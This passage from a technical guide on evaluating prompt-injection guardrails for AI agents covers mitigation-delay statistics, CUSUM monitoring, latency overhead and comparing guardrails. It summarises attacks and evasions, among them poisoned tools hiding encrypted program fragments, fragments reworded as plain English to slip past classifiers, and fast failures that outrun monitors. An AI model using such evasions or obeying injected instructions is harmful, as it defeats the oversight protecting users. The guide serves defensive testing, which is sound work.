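nᵢ is the number of unmitigated attacks still under observation just before step i, and dᵢ is the number the guardrail mitigates at that step. The estimated share of attacks mitigated by step t is 1 − S(t).

Suppose a guardrail mitigates 40 of 100 attacks at step 1. Ten of the remaining episodes then crash, and the guardrail mitigates 10 of the other 50 at step 2. The estimated share of attacks still unmitigated after step 2 is S(2) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the estimate is 52% mitigated. Counting the crashed episodes as misses would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 56%. The 52% estimate assumes the crashed episodes would have been mitigated at the same rate as the other 50, which is reasonable only if the crashes had nothing to do with the attack or the guardrail.

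### When harm comes first

Completed harm is a competing event because it makes timely mitigation impossible. Once the tax documents have left the company, the guardrail can no longer stop the attack in time. Treating completed harm as censoring exaggerates the guardrail's success.

| Invented attacks | Still open before the step | Mitigated | Then caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
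| Step 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The guardrail stopped 60 of the 100 attacks. A Kaplan-Meier calculation that treats harm as censoring gives S(2) = (1 − 50/100) × (1 − 10/20) = 0.25, which suggests that the guardrail stopped 75%. The calculation treats the 30 attacks that caused harm at step 1 as if the guardrail could still have stopped half of them at step 2.

The Aalen-Johansen method avoids this error. It estimates the cumulative incidence of mitigation, the share of all attacks that the guardrail has mitigated by a given step, in two stages that Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) set out in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*:

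1. For each step, calculate the share of attacks that have so far had neither event. It is 100% before step 1 and 20% before step 2.
2. Multiply that share by the proportion of open attacks that the guardrail mitigates at the step, and add up the results. Here that is 100% × 50/100 + 20% × 10/20 = 60%.

The same calculation for harm gives 30% + 20% × 10/20 = 40%. The two curves and the share of attacks still open always add up to 100%, which is a useful check on the software.

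Medical researchers face this problem when a patient dies before the event they are studying. For example, a patient who dies after a hip replacement can no longer need a second operation, so treating deaths as censoring overestimates the risk of one (*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*). Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021) measured this error for 186 types of side effect in 17 clinical trials in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*. The Kaplan-Meier estimates were on average about 1.2 times the Aalen-Johansen ones, compared with 1.25 times in the invented example.

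The Kaplan-Meier estimate describes a hypothetical situation. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes it as the risk of an event "as if nothing else could happen before", and says that presenting such estimates is justified. For guardrails, it could in principle separate the guardrail's speed from the attacker's. But this requires assuming that the attacks that caused harm early were no harder to stop than the rest, which a tester can't check. A team that wants to know how many attacks a guardrail will stop needs the 60% figure.

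The tester often needs neither method. Stegherr and colleagues point out that the Aalen-Johansen estimate equals the plain proportion when there is no censoring. If every episode ends in mitigation or harm, or runs to the horizon, the tester can divide the number of mitigated attacks by the total.

The tester has to decide which endings count as competing events. Stegherr and colleagues included both death and stopping treatment early, since patients usually stopped for reasons related to the disease or the therapy. Similarly, if a guardrail's slow checks cause a session to time out, the tester shouldn't treat that episode as randomly censored.

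To account for competing events, the restricted mean should count an attack that causes harm for the full horizon, because the attack remains unmitigated. With a horizon of ten steps, the restricted mean in the example is (50 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 40 × 10)/100 = 4.7 steps. Calkins and colleagues instead used the average time before either treatment or death, because they were studying how long HIV patients waited for treatment, and a patient who has died is no longer waiting.

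That measure would be misleading for guardrails, because one that stopped no attacks could look faster than one that stopped 60. It gives 1.2 steps in the example, but would fall to 1.0 if all 100 attacks caused harm at step 1.

### Early alarms and ignored injections

An alarm raised before the agent is exposed to the injection is a false alarm, even in an attack episode. If the alarm ends the task, the agent never receives the injection. Recording this as mitigation with zero delay would give a good score to a guardrail that flags everything at the first step. The tester should count the alarm as a false positive and use scores recorded without blocking to see whether the guardrail would also have flagged the injection. If false alarms are limited to 1% of tasks, those before exposure should affect no more than about three of the 300 invented episodes.

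Injections that the agent ignores cause a less obvious bias. Episodes with these injections end with neither mitigation nor harm. The tester should record them as a third outcome, not as censored, because nothing more can happen in them.

Suppose the agent would ignore 20 of 100 injections. Guardrail A removes 16 of those 20 before the agent reads them. Guardrail B judges only the agent's actions, so it blocks none of them. Counting each unstopped injection as a ten-step miss adds 0.4 steps to A's restricted mean delay and 2 steps to B's, although none of the 20 could have caused harm.

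To correct this, the tester can run each attack several times without a guardrail and calculate a separate restricted mean for the attacks that usually succeed. The harm curve needs no correction, because an injection that the agent ignores never adds to it. A comparison of A and B should therefore show the harm curves as well as the mitigation curves.

### Intervals for delays

The bootstrap used for block rates, which resamples whole tasks, also works for delays. The tester stores each episode's delay and how the episode ended, then recalculates the delay curves, the restricted means and their difference in every resample, keeping the horizon fixed.

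If clustering inflates the variance of the difference 1.6-fold, as assumed for the block rates, the interval for B's advantage widens from (−0.16, 0.56) to about (−0.25, 0.65) steps. B's higher block rate and small lead in restricted mean both favour it, but both results are also consistent with no difference.

The median delay is of little use in this test. It is zero for both guardrails because each stops more than half of the attacks immediately, and it would probably be zero in every bootstrap resample.

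Calkins and colleagues drew individual patients, which is appropriate when patients' outcomes are independent, but test cases for language models rarely are. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) studied users who try to talk an agent into harmful tasks, rather than injections. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans on each of 176 prompts, and the researchers treated prompts that had not succeeded by then as censored. They plotted Kaplan-Meier curves of the share of prompts that had succeeded after each plan, and summarised each curve by the area under it. Two models with the same final success rate can differ in this area if attacks on one succeed sooner.

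The published confidence intervals for the curves use Greenwood's formula, which assumes independent cases, but the 176 prompts are four versions of each of 44 tasks. If all four versions of a task always had the same outcome, the correct intervals would be about twice as wide. The real correlation is probably weaker, so the published intervals are likely too narrow, but by less than that.

### How much warning a monitor gives

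Missed cases also affect claims about how early a monitor gives a warning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied chatbots that had given a correct answer and then received up to eight messages pressing them to change it. Their monitor estimated the risk of a wrong answer within the next two turns. It gave a warning in 76% of the 88 test conversations that went wrong, with a median lead of two turns.

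The average lead was 2.3 turns among conversations with a warning. Counting the others as having no lead reduces it to about 1.7.

The monitor also raised an alert in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed correct, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 32%. Some of these alerts may not have been false alarms, because the researchers stopped after eight messages and a ninth might have changed the answer. Benign test tasks for a guardrail avoid this ambiguity because they contain no attack.

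*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer warning time for an unusual attack. Poisoned tools add four encrypted fragments of a program to their ordinary results, so no single result contains the whole program. After the agents finish, a component controlled by the attacker collects the fragments, decrypts them and runs the program. The agents never obey an injected instruction, so the attack has no onset in the usual sense. Exposure occurs when the first fragment arrives.

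The researchers recorded 2,082 runs with five language models. They trained a classifier on partial runs and set its threshold to flag 1% of the runs without fragments.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 1,101 | 1.1% |
| Fragments present, but the program did not run | 553 | About 80% (calculated) |
| Fragments present and the program ran | 428 | 99.5% |

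Among the flagged attacks, the median alarm came twelve steps before the end of the run. Only 0.9% of the alarms came before the first fragment, about the rate expected from false alarms alone.

The study also gives a false-alarm rate of 27.6%, which counts every flag in a run where the program did not execute. Most of those runs contained a real attack that failed, and a guardrail should flag those too. The 27.6% is useful for predicting which attacks will succeed, but the relevant figure for a false-positive budget is 1.1%.

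The paper's tables include no confidence intervals. The 99.5% corresponds to 426 of 428 attacks, which would give a Wilson interval of 98.3% to 99.9% if the runs were independent. The five models worked on the same tasks, so the runs weren't independent and the uncertainty is larger.

The twelve steps of warning depend more on the attack than on the detector. Runs lasted 14 steps on average, and the program could execute only after the last one, so any alarm during the run came in time. The researchers acknowledge that an attack that assembled its program earlier would leave less warning. They scored recorded runs and did not stop any. Acting on the warning would require a trusted control that can keep the fragments from reaching the attacker's component.

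A version of the classifier trained only on complete runs shows how the threshold affects the delay.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Median step of first alarm | Median steps left | Runs without fragments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 delayed the median alarm by three steps and lowered the detection rate by 13 percentage points. Attacks that were never flagged have no alarm step, so the medians probably understate the added delay.

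The detection rate also depends on how conspicuous the fragments are. Encrypted text is long and looks random, and a classifier that read only the current tool output caught between 93.7% and 100% of the attacks. The researchers then rewrote the fragments as ordinary English words and withheld the length of the output from the classifiers. At the same 1% budget, detection fell to 30.4% for the classifier that read only the current output and 44.4% for the one that read the whole run so far. Reading earlier steps helped only when each output was weak evidence by itself.

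### Waiting for more evidence

A guardrail that combines weak evidence from several steps has to wait for it. Statisticians study this trade-off as sequential detection, and a standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of suspicion:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ).

Here zₜ measures how unusual step t is, in standard deviations above the benign average. Subtracting the allowance κ at every step keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The total Sₜ never falls below zero, so a long harmless history can't cancel out later evidence. The guardrail raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h.

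For such a monitor, the average delay is the mean number of steps from the start of an attack to the alarm, and the time between false alarms is the mean number of benign steps before an alarm. The table is an invented example that assumes independent, normally distributed scores and κ = 0.5. A weak attack raises every score by one standard deviation, and a strong attack by three.

| Invented monitor | Benign steps between false alarms | Average delay, weak attack | Average delay, strong attack |
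|---|---|---|---|
| Each step judged alone, threshold 2.75 | About 340 | 25 steps | 1.7 steps |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | About 120 | 6 steps | 1.8 steps |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | About 340 | 8 steps | 2.2 steps |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | About 930 | 10 steps | 2.6 steps |

Raising the CUSUM threshold h by one adds about two steps of delay for a weak attack and nearly triples the time between false alarms. At the same rate of false alarms, CUSUM with h = 4 detects a weak attack three times as fast as a test that checks each step separately, but it is slightly slower for a strong attack.

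For 12-step tasks, the 1% budget allows roughly one false alarm in 1,200 steps, which requires a threshold slightly above 5. The conversion is rough because the total resets to zero in each task. Dubey instead sets the threshold from the highest total in each healthy episode, just as A and B are calibrated on the highest score in each task.

The average delay in the table assumes that the attack continues until the alarm. An agent may complete a harmful action in two or three steps, so a monitor that takes eight to raise an alarm will usually miss it. The tester therefore has to measure how many attacks the monitor stops before they cause harm.

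Dubey's main monitor predicts each step's measurements from those of earlier steps and feeds the prediction errors into CUSUM. He compared it with a detector that has no memory of earlier steps, on 1,002 episodes with deliberately introduced failures. The CUSUM monitor had a higher detection rate, and its advantage grew with the time available, from 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained after the failure began to 40 points when at least nine remained.

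On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of the 771 failures ended within three steps of onset, and neither the CUSUM monitor nor the other detector caught any of these. Only 7% of the failures lasted nine steps or more. CUSUM caught 51% of those, and the other detector caught 17%. Over all the failures, CUSUM caught 4.8% at a false-alarm budget of 5%, about as many as random alarms would catch.

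The false-alarm rate also did not carry over from one agent to another. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent using a Qwen model and applied it to one using a Llama model, the monitor flagged 75% of the healthy episodes. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent restored its ability to tell failures from healthy episodes.

Dubey studied failures rather than injections, but the time limit applies to both. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, hijacked agents usually obeyed the injected instructions at the next step. That leaves CUSUM almost no evidence to accumulate, so a team needs a check that can act on a single tool output or a single proposed call.

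## Measuring latency and overhead

Overhead is the extra time, model calls, tokens or money an agent uses because a guardrail is present. Most tasks contain no attack, so most overhead occurs in benign tasks. Reports often give the time per check, which may be only milliseconds, but users wait for whole tasks. If an agent has to wait for 12 checks during a 60-second benign task, the user waits for all 12.

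| Invented guardrail | Time per check | Time added per task | Total task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 ms | 0.48 s | 60.48 s (+0.8%) |
| B | 900 ms | 10.8 s | 70.8 s (+18%) |

These totals assume that the agent behaves the same way with and without the guardrail. The tester has to time whole tasks to find out whether it does.

### Time, calls, tokens and cost

The time per check runs from when the agent's program sends an item to the guardrail until the program receives a verdict. The time added per task is the difference between task times with and without the guardrail, measured from the user's request to the final answer. It includes all of the guardrail's effects on task time, such as a retry after a false alarm. In their survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues similarly define extra delay as the difference between average response times with and without the guardrail.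 They also measure the rise in peak GPU memory, which matters to a team that runs the guardrail on its own hardware.

Counts of model calls and tokens depend less on hardware than times in seconds do, so other teams can reproduce them more easily. But these measures can give different impressions of the same guardrail. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that replays the agent's next step after a tool output, with the user's request or the tool output altered. If the proposed action depends on suspicious text in the tool output, the guardrail removes that text and lets the agent continue. The paper reports timings for the guardrail with the model Qwen3-Max on AgentDojo.

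| Average per run | Without AgentSentry | With AgentSentry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: time | 17.09 s | 37.95 s | 2.22 |
| Benign: model calls | 4.49 | 8.04 | 1.79 |
| Benign: tokens | 4,654 | 11,698 | 2.51 |
| Attacked: time | 26.37 s | 50.10 s | 1.90 |
| Attacked: model calls | 4.53 | 9.59 | 2.12 |
| Attacked: tokens | 13,797 | 27,480 | 1.99 |

On benign tasks, the overhead is 79% in model calls, 122% in time and 151% in tokens. A vendor could understate the overhead by quoting only calls, because the extra calls used almost twice as many tokens on average as the agent's own. A tester should report all three measures, with input and output tokens listed separately because providers price them differently.

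### A timing protocol

The tester runs the same benign tasks with and without the guardrail, on the same hardware and under the same load. The threshold stays at the setting used to measure block rates. Four precautions keep other causes of delay out of the result:

1. **Warm up both systems.** The first request may include the time needed to load a model into memory. The tester sends a fixed number of warm-up requests and discards their times. If the deployed guardrail often starts cold, the tester measures cold starts separately.
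2. **Alternate the runs.** For each task, the tester chooses at random whether the guarded or the unguarded run comes first. If all the guarded runs took place at a busy time of day, the slower servers would look like overhead. Random order also balances any speed-up on the second run from a provider's cache.
3. **State the network time.** Recording each check's duration both at the agent and inside the guardrail shows how much time goes to the network and to queues. If A ran in a distant data centre and each check spent another 60 ms on the network, A would add 1.2 seconds per task instead of 0.48.
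4. **Keep the timeouts.** Suppose 2% of A's checks time out after 30 seconds and the rest take 40 ms. The average wait is then about 640 ms. A tester who deleted the timeouts as errors would report 40 ms.

The report should also specify whether a timeout lets the item through or stops the task, since stopping the task can turn a slow check into a false positive.

### Runs that end early

When a guardrail stops a task, the episode ends early, which can make the agent seem faster. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails on agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. Their latency ratio divides the average episode time with a guardrail by the average without one. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model, a version of Llama Guard that read the agent's plans had a ratio of 0.91 on safe tasks, meaning that episodes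 took 9% less time on average with the guardrail.

But the guardrail had wrongly blocked 18.39% of those safe tasks, and the average included the blocked episodes. If a blocked episode took half as long as usual and the guardrail added no time to the others, the ratio would be 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91. Half is plausible, because when the same kind of check stopped attacks on a GPT-4o agent, the episodes took between 30% and 88% of their unguarded time. Wang and colleagues say that their ratio reflects the time of the whole guarded system rather than the time each decision takes.

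The delay a guardrail adds can be separated from the shorter run time of tasks it wrongly stops. For example, a hypothetical guardrail might add 5 seconds to each 60-second task but wrongly stop 20 of 100 tasks after 10 seconds.

| Invented measure | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tasks | 60 s | 54 s |
| Average over the 80 tasks finished in both conditions | 60 s | 65 s |
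| Total time divided by finished tasks | 60 s | 67.5 s |

The average over all tasks correctly measures how long the system was busy, but users of the 80 finished tasks waited 5 seconds longer. The last row also counts the time spent on tasks that produced nothing as guardrail overhead. A report should include the first two rows and the number of finished tasks. Finished tasks may be shorter or simpler than the ones the guardrail stopped, so the second row must use the same 80 tasks in both conditions.

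Stopping benign tasks early can mask part of a guardrail's delay, even when the guardrail meets its false-positive budget. If A stops 1% of benign tasks halfway through, it saves about 30 seconds on each, or an average of 0.3 seconds across all benign tasks. That offsets more than half of the 0.48 seconds its checks add.

A guardrail can block most safe tasks and still slow the agent down. Wang and colleagues found that RoboSafe, which checks every low-level action and can make the agent replan, blocked 91% of safe tasks on the GPT-4o agent and had a latency ratio of 4.45. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it blocked 75% and had a ratio of 20.4. The ratio depends on how long the unguarded agent takes as well as on the guardrail, so a report should also give the latency in seconds.

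### Attacked and benign runs apart

A correct block also ends a run early, so attack episodes can make a guardrail's overhead look low. For example, in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding checks to language models, in front of a model that reads security logs. The toolkit first calls the model to check whether the incoming text contains an attack. If the text passes, a second call produces the answer and a third checks it, so a passed request needs three model calls, while a blocked request needs one.

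Response times had two peaks, at about 0.5 seconds for blocked requests and about 10 to 15 seconds for passed requests. Few requests would have taken close to the average of the two groups. The toolkit caught 189 of 200 attacks and blocked one of 1,000 benign log lines, so nearly all the fast responses were to attacks. The median response time was 14.14 seconds with the toolkit and 0.31 seconds without it.

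If 60% of the requests had been attacks, more than half would have ended at the first check, and the median would have dropped to roughly half a second, even though the delay for benign requests would have been the same. The median can also hide an improvement. When Koutidis and colleagues added a simple text filter that stopped 50 disguised attacks without any model call, the median changed only slightly, to 14.11 seconds, because the typical request was benign.

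Another of their experiments shows why latency and detection must be reported for the same configuration. When a smaller model screened requests first and passed only suspicious ones to the full toolkit, median latency fell to 0.18 seconds, but detection also fell from 94.5% to 58%. Reporting the 0.18-second median with the 94.5% detection rate would combine results from two different configurations.

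In the AgentSentry test, the time ratio was 1.90 for attacked runs and 2.22 for benign runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that stopping an injection can spare the agent the steps it would have taken for the attacker, and benign runs have no such steps to skip. The comparison isn't clean, because the 560 attacked runs all came from AgentDojo's office tasks and the 97 benign ones came from all four of its task suites. Even so, pooling the runs would be misleading. The pooled ratio is 1.93 because most of the test runs were attacks, but if one task in 1,000 contained an injection in actual use, the ratio would be very close to the benign 2.22.

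### When the guardrail changes the agent's behaviour

Some overhead comes from the agent's reaction to the guardrail. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a guardrail for coding agents that intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle nearly all of these calls, and a language model judges the rest. The paper compares the guardrail with others on 85 benign programming tasks.

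| Guardrail | Agent's model cost per task | Guardrail's model cost per task | Guardrail's model calls | Change in average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0095 | – | – | – |
| AgentSpec | $0.0107 | $0 | 0 | −2% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | $0.0097 | $0.0003 | 1.0 | −6% |
| AgentBouncer | $0.0094 | $0.0037 | 7.8 | +79% |
| AgentSentinel | $0.0104 | $0.0338 | 63.7 | +356% |

AgentBouncer raised the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds and the model cost by 38%. Nearly all the extra cost came from the guardrail's own model calls. AgentSpec uses fixed rules and makes no model calls, but the agent's own cost still rose by 12%. Its rules caused about a quarter of the benign tool calls to fail, so the agent probably spent tokens trying other approaches. With LlamaGuard-Tool, which refused 72% of benign tool calls, the agent's own cost more than doubled, to $0.0202 per task, and the agent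 completed only about 1% of the tasks.

LlamaGuard-Prompt classifies the initial prompt once and blocks the run if the prompt looks unsafe. Over 340 attack runs, average time was 13% lower with it than without a guardrail, although 84% of the attacks succeeded. It blocked none of the benign prompts and added a model call, yet those runs were 6% shorter. An extra check can't speed up an agent that otherwise does the same work, so the 6% difference is probably random variation between runs. It gives a rough idea of the noise in the test, and AgentSpec's 2% saving is well within that noise.

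The 38% increase in cost also depends on the price of the agent's model. AgentBouncer added $0.0036 per task. If the agent's model cost ten times as much and the guardrail's model stayed the same, that amount would raise the cost by less than 4%. Over 1,000 tasks, the guardrail would cost $3.60 and add 13 hours of running time, so the delay is likely to matter more than the money.

### From milliseconds per check to seconds per task

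Per-check times can seem negligible compared with these results. *DreamGuard* reports an average of 25 ms per call for a guardrail that keeps a compact running summary of the episode instead of giving a language model the whole history. If an agent waited for 12 such calls, they would add 0.3 seconds to its task.

Multiplying is right when the agent waits for every check and does nothing else meanwhile. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, add up times in this way for a system of six agents that send each other messages. Signing a message takes 3 ms and scanning it for instructions takes 12 ms. For a workflow with 15 messages, that gives

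15 × (3 + 12) ms = 225 ms,

or 4.7% of a 4.8-second workflow. The sum leaves out a third check, which looks for unusual communication patterns while the agents keep working.

Leaving that check out of the delay is reasonable if it has its own computing capacity, but it still belongs in the cost because it uses hardware or paid model calls. If it shares a processor with the agents, it can slow them down without being recorded as waiting time. The total could also be too high, because some delays may not postpone the final answer. For example, two agents may exchange messages while a third is doing longer work that the workflow needs.

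For checks that run in parallel, the rule depends on what the agent is waiting for:

- One check after another adds c₁ + c₂, the sum of their times.
- Two checks started together add max(c₁, c₂), the time of the slower one.
- A check that runs beside other necessary work of length m adds max(0, c − m).

Running A's 40 ms check and B's 900 ms check in parallel on the same item would therefore add 900 ms, not 940 ms. B's check would add no latency if it ran alongside three seconds of other necessary work. But the mitigation delay may grow if that work is the action under review.

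When checks run in parallel, the agent waits for the slowest one, so the average wait has to be calculated from the maximum time in each run, not from each check's average. Suppose two checks each take 0.5 or 1.3 seconds with equal probability, independently of each other. Each averages 0.9 seconds, but the slower one takes 1.3 seconds in three cases out of four, so the average wait is 1.1 seconds.

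A per-check average is even less informative when most checks are trivial. AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions per benign task, and its language model made only 7.8 of them, at 3.3 seconds each. That is about 25 seconds of model time per task, which averages to 0.9 ms per decision, although the guardrail added 47 seconds to each task.

The 25 seconds also account for only about half of the 47 seconds, a gap that shows up only when the whole task is measured. Joos and Pradel attribute the slowdown to the model's decisions, but intercepting the other system calls takes time too, and 0.8 ms for each would be enough to make up the rest. Changes in the agent's behaviour and random variation could also contribute.

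### Intervals for the added time

Since every benign task runs in both conditions, the tester can subtract the times task by task. If dᵢ is the guarded time minus the unguarded time for task i, the added time is the average of the dᵢ, with a 95% confidence interval of about

d̄ ± 1.96 s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of tasks.

Pairing removes the variation between short and long tasks. Suppose that in the invented test with 1,000 benign tasks, average run time has a standard deviation of 40 seconds across tasks, and repeated runs of the same task have a standard deviation of 10.6 seconds. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and their mean has a margin of error of 0.9 seconds. Treating the guarded and unguarded runs as separate samples would give a margin of 3.6 seconds.

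For B, the paired interval is 9.9 to 11.7 seconds, which is precise enough for practical decisions. For A, it is −0.45 to 1.41 seconds, so we can't conclude from it that A slows the agent. Narrowing A's interval to ±0.1 seconds would take about 86,000 tasks. Timing A's 12,000 individual checks gives a much better estimate of the delay they cause, but the whole-task test is still useful for ruling out a large effect on the agent's behaviour.

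To report overhead as a ratio, the tester should usually divide the total guarded time by the total unguarded time. This ratio of means shows how much longer the whole workload takes. It differs from the average of the tasks' own ratios, which gives short and long tasks equal weight. If a guardrail adds 10 seconds to both a 10-second task and a 100-second task, the ratio of means is 130/110 = 1.18, while the tasks' own ratios are 2.0 and 1.1, which average 1.55.

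The same bootstrap used for block rates gives the confidence interval for overhead. The tester resamples whole tasks, or groups of tasks that share a template, and keeps each task's two times (with and without the guardrail) paired.

The AgentSentry and AgentBouncer times come without confidence intervals, which can't be calculated from averages alone. With 97 paired tasks, AgentSentry's extra 20.86 seconds would be statistically insignificant only if the differences between guarded and unguarded times had a standard deviation above about 105 seconds, nearly three times the average guarded run. For AgentBouncer's 85 tasks, the standard deviation would have to exceed about 220 seconds, twice the average guarded run. Both slowdowns are therefore almost certainly real, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The data can't support a ranking of guardrails that differ by a few seconds, such as AgentSentry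 at 50.10 seconds and its competitor AttriGuard at 53.17 on the attacked runs.

### Percentiles

An average can hide occasional long waits, so latency reports often add the 95th and 99th percentiles, the times that 5% and 1% of measurements exceed. In the NeMo Guardrails test, these were 27.41 and 32.90 seconds, while the median was 14.14 seconds.

Multiplying a single check's latency percentile by the number of checks doesn't give the latency percentile for a task. With 12 checks per task, multiplying the 95th percentile by 12 describes a task in which every check is slow. If each check independently has a 5% chance of being slow, the chance that a task contains at least one slow check is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so a delay that is rare among individual checks can affect almost half of all tasks.

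The tester can find an interval for a percentile by sorting the measurements, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Each independent measurement has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile. The number that do so among n measurements therefore follows a binomial distribution. The sorted values in positions r and s enclose the true percentile with probability

P(r ≤ K < s), where K ~ Binomial(n, 0.95).

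With 200 measurements, the 184th and 197th smallest values bound the 95th percentile with 96.7% confidence. The interval misses the true percentile only if fewer than 184 or more than 196 measurements fall below it.

Estimating the 99th percentile takes more data. The largest of n measurements exceeds the true 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is only 86.6% for n = 200 and reaches 95% at n = 299. A tester needs the same number of tasks, all without a false alarm, to claim a false-positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. With fewer than 299 measurements, the 99th percentile has no finite 95% upper bound. Software will still print a 99th percentile, but it may be far too low.

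Timeouts also limit which percentiles can be measured. If 2% of checks time out after 30 seconds, the 95th percentile is unaffected, but the tester knows only that the 99th is at least 30 seconds.

All these numbers are based on the assumption that measurements are independent. But one long document can slow several checks in the same task, and a busy server can slow every task for ten minutes. Two hundred checks from 17 tasks may then contain little more information than 17 independent measurements. The tester can account for this by resampling whole tasks. If slow periods last longer than a task, the tester should spread the runs over several days and resample blocks of time.

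### Load tests that leave out the waiting

Timings from a single agent don't show how long tasks take when many agents share a guardrail. Suppose B's server handles one check at a time. An agent that makes 12 checks of 0.9 seconds in a 70.8-second task keeps the server busy 15% of the time. Six such agents would keep it busy more than 90% of the time, so checks would often queue. Seven agents working at that pace would need more than 100% of the server's time, so tasks would take longer than 70.8 seconds even if each check still took 0.9 seconds once it started. A load test should therefore use the number of agents expected in deployment.

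A common design for latency tests misses queueing delay because the test program waits for each answer before sending the next request. When the guardrail stalls, the program stops sending requests, although real agents would have kept submitting them.

Suppose a test is meant to send ten requests per second for 100 seconds, and the guardrail normally answers in 40 ms but freezes once for ten seconds. A program that waits for each answer before sending the next request records about 900 fast answers and one slow one, so its 99th percentile is 40 ms. If the requests had arrived on schedule, 100 of the 1,000 would have arrived during the freeze. Even if the guardrail answered them all as soon as it recovered, they would have waited up to ten seconds, and the 99th percentile would be about nine seconds.

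To avoid this error, the tester sends requests on a fixed schedule and times each one from when it was due. For agents, the schedule should apply to the start of tasks, because new users don't wait for other people's tasks to finish. Within a task, the agent waits for each verdict before continuing.

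## Comparing two guardrails in one report

In the invented test, guardrail B stops more attacks than guardrail A but makes each task take about ten seconds longer. The choice depends on how certain B's advantage is and how much the extra time matters.

| Invented result | A | B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks interrupted, of 1,000 | 10, or 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) | 10, or 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) | No difference (interval not computed) |
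| Attacks stopped, of 300 episodes in 60 tasks | 240, or 80% (75.1% to 84.1%) | 255, or 85% (80.5% to 88.6%) | 5 points higher (−0.5 to 10.5) |
| Restricted mean delay from exposure, 300 attacks, ten-step horizon | 2.0 steps (interval not computed) | 1.8 steps (interval not computed) | 0.2 steps shorter (−0.25 to 0.65) |
| Time added per task, 1,000 benign tasks | 0.48 s (−0.45 to 1.41) | 10.8 s (9.9 to 11.7) | 10.3 s longer (interval not computed) |

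The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the differences in blocking and delay account for clustering by task, but the intervals for each guardrail's block rate treat the 300 episodes as independent. With clustering, A's interval is wider, from 71.8% to 86.3%. Correcting B's interval in the same way requires B's block rate on each of the 60 tasks.

Intervals for the two separate delays also require per-task results. An interval for the 10.3-second difference requires A's and B's times matched by task, although the difference is so large that the interval would hardly affect the choice. For the difference in false-positive rates, the tester needs to know how many benign tasks were interrupted by both guardrails. Even if no task was interrupted by both, the interval would extend only about 0.9 percentage points either side of zero.

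The table omits monetary cost because the invented test didn't record token counts or prices. It also omits attack success rate, which would require knowing how many of the missed attacks reached their goal.

### Choosing between A and B

A team whose users wait for answers should choose A. B almost certainly takes ten seconds longer, while its advantage in block rate could be anywhere from zero to ten points. Mitigation delay gives no clear reason to choose B either, since the interval for the difference includes zero and A does better at a horizon of five steps.

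The extra running time B needs to stop one more attack than A depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 contains an injection, B's five-point advantage means one more stopped attack in every 20,000 tasks, and B adds about 57 hours of running time over those tasks. At the upper limit of the interval, each extra stopped attack takes about 27 hours. At the lower limit, B stops slightly fewer attacks than A, so the extra time brings no benefit. The agent would have ignored some of these attacks anyway, so preventing one that would have caused actual harm takes more time than these estimates.

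The choice is different for an agent that processes payments overnight, because nobody is waiting and one fraudulent transfer may cost more than many hours of computing. B is then a reasonable bet even though the test hasn't shown that it is better, since the team loses little if the two guardrails are equally effective. Firmer evidence would require about 150 attack tasks instead of 60.

The team could also use both guardrails, because they miss different attacks. Together they stopped 270 of the 300 invented attacks, or 90%. But they would also interrupt between 10 and 20 of the 1,000 benign tasks, which probably exceeds the 1% budget. The team would have to raise the thresholds and test the combination on new data, and users would still wait about 11 seconds longer per task.

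### Superiority, non-inferiority and equality

The tester can claim that B is superior only if the whole confidence interval for its advantage lies above zero. The interval starts at −0.5 points, so the test narrowly fails to show superiority.

A weaker claim is non-inferiority, which means that any loss from using one guardrail instead of another is smaller than a stated margin. The margin is the largest loss the team would accept in return for some other benefit. Suppose the team would give up three points of block rate to save ten seconds per task. A's block rate minus B's is −5 points, with an interval from −10.5 to 0.5. The interval extends well below −3, so the test doesn't show that A is non-inferior to B. If the team chooses A for its speed, it may lose as much as 10.5 points of block rate.

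B is non-inferior to A at the same margin, since −0.5 is above −3. This is less useful because B is slower and needs a real advantage to justify its use.

Testers should set the margin before seeing the results, based on the consequences of missed attacks. If an agent faces 100 injections a year, a three-point margin means accepting three more missed attacks in that year. A tester who set the margin after seeing these results could choose 11 points and declare A non-inferior.

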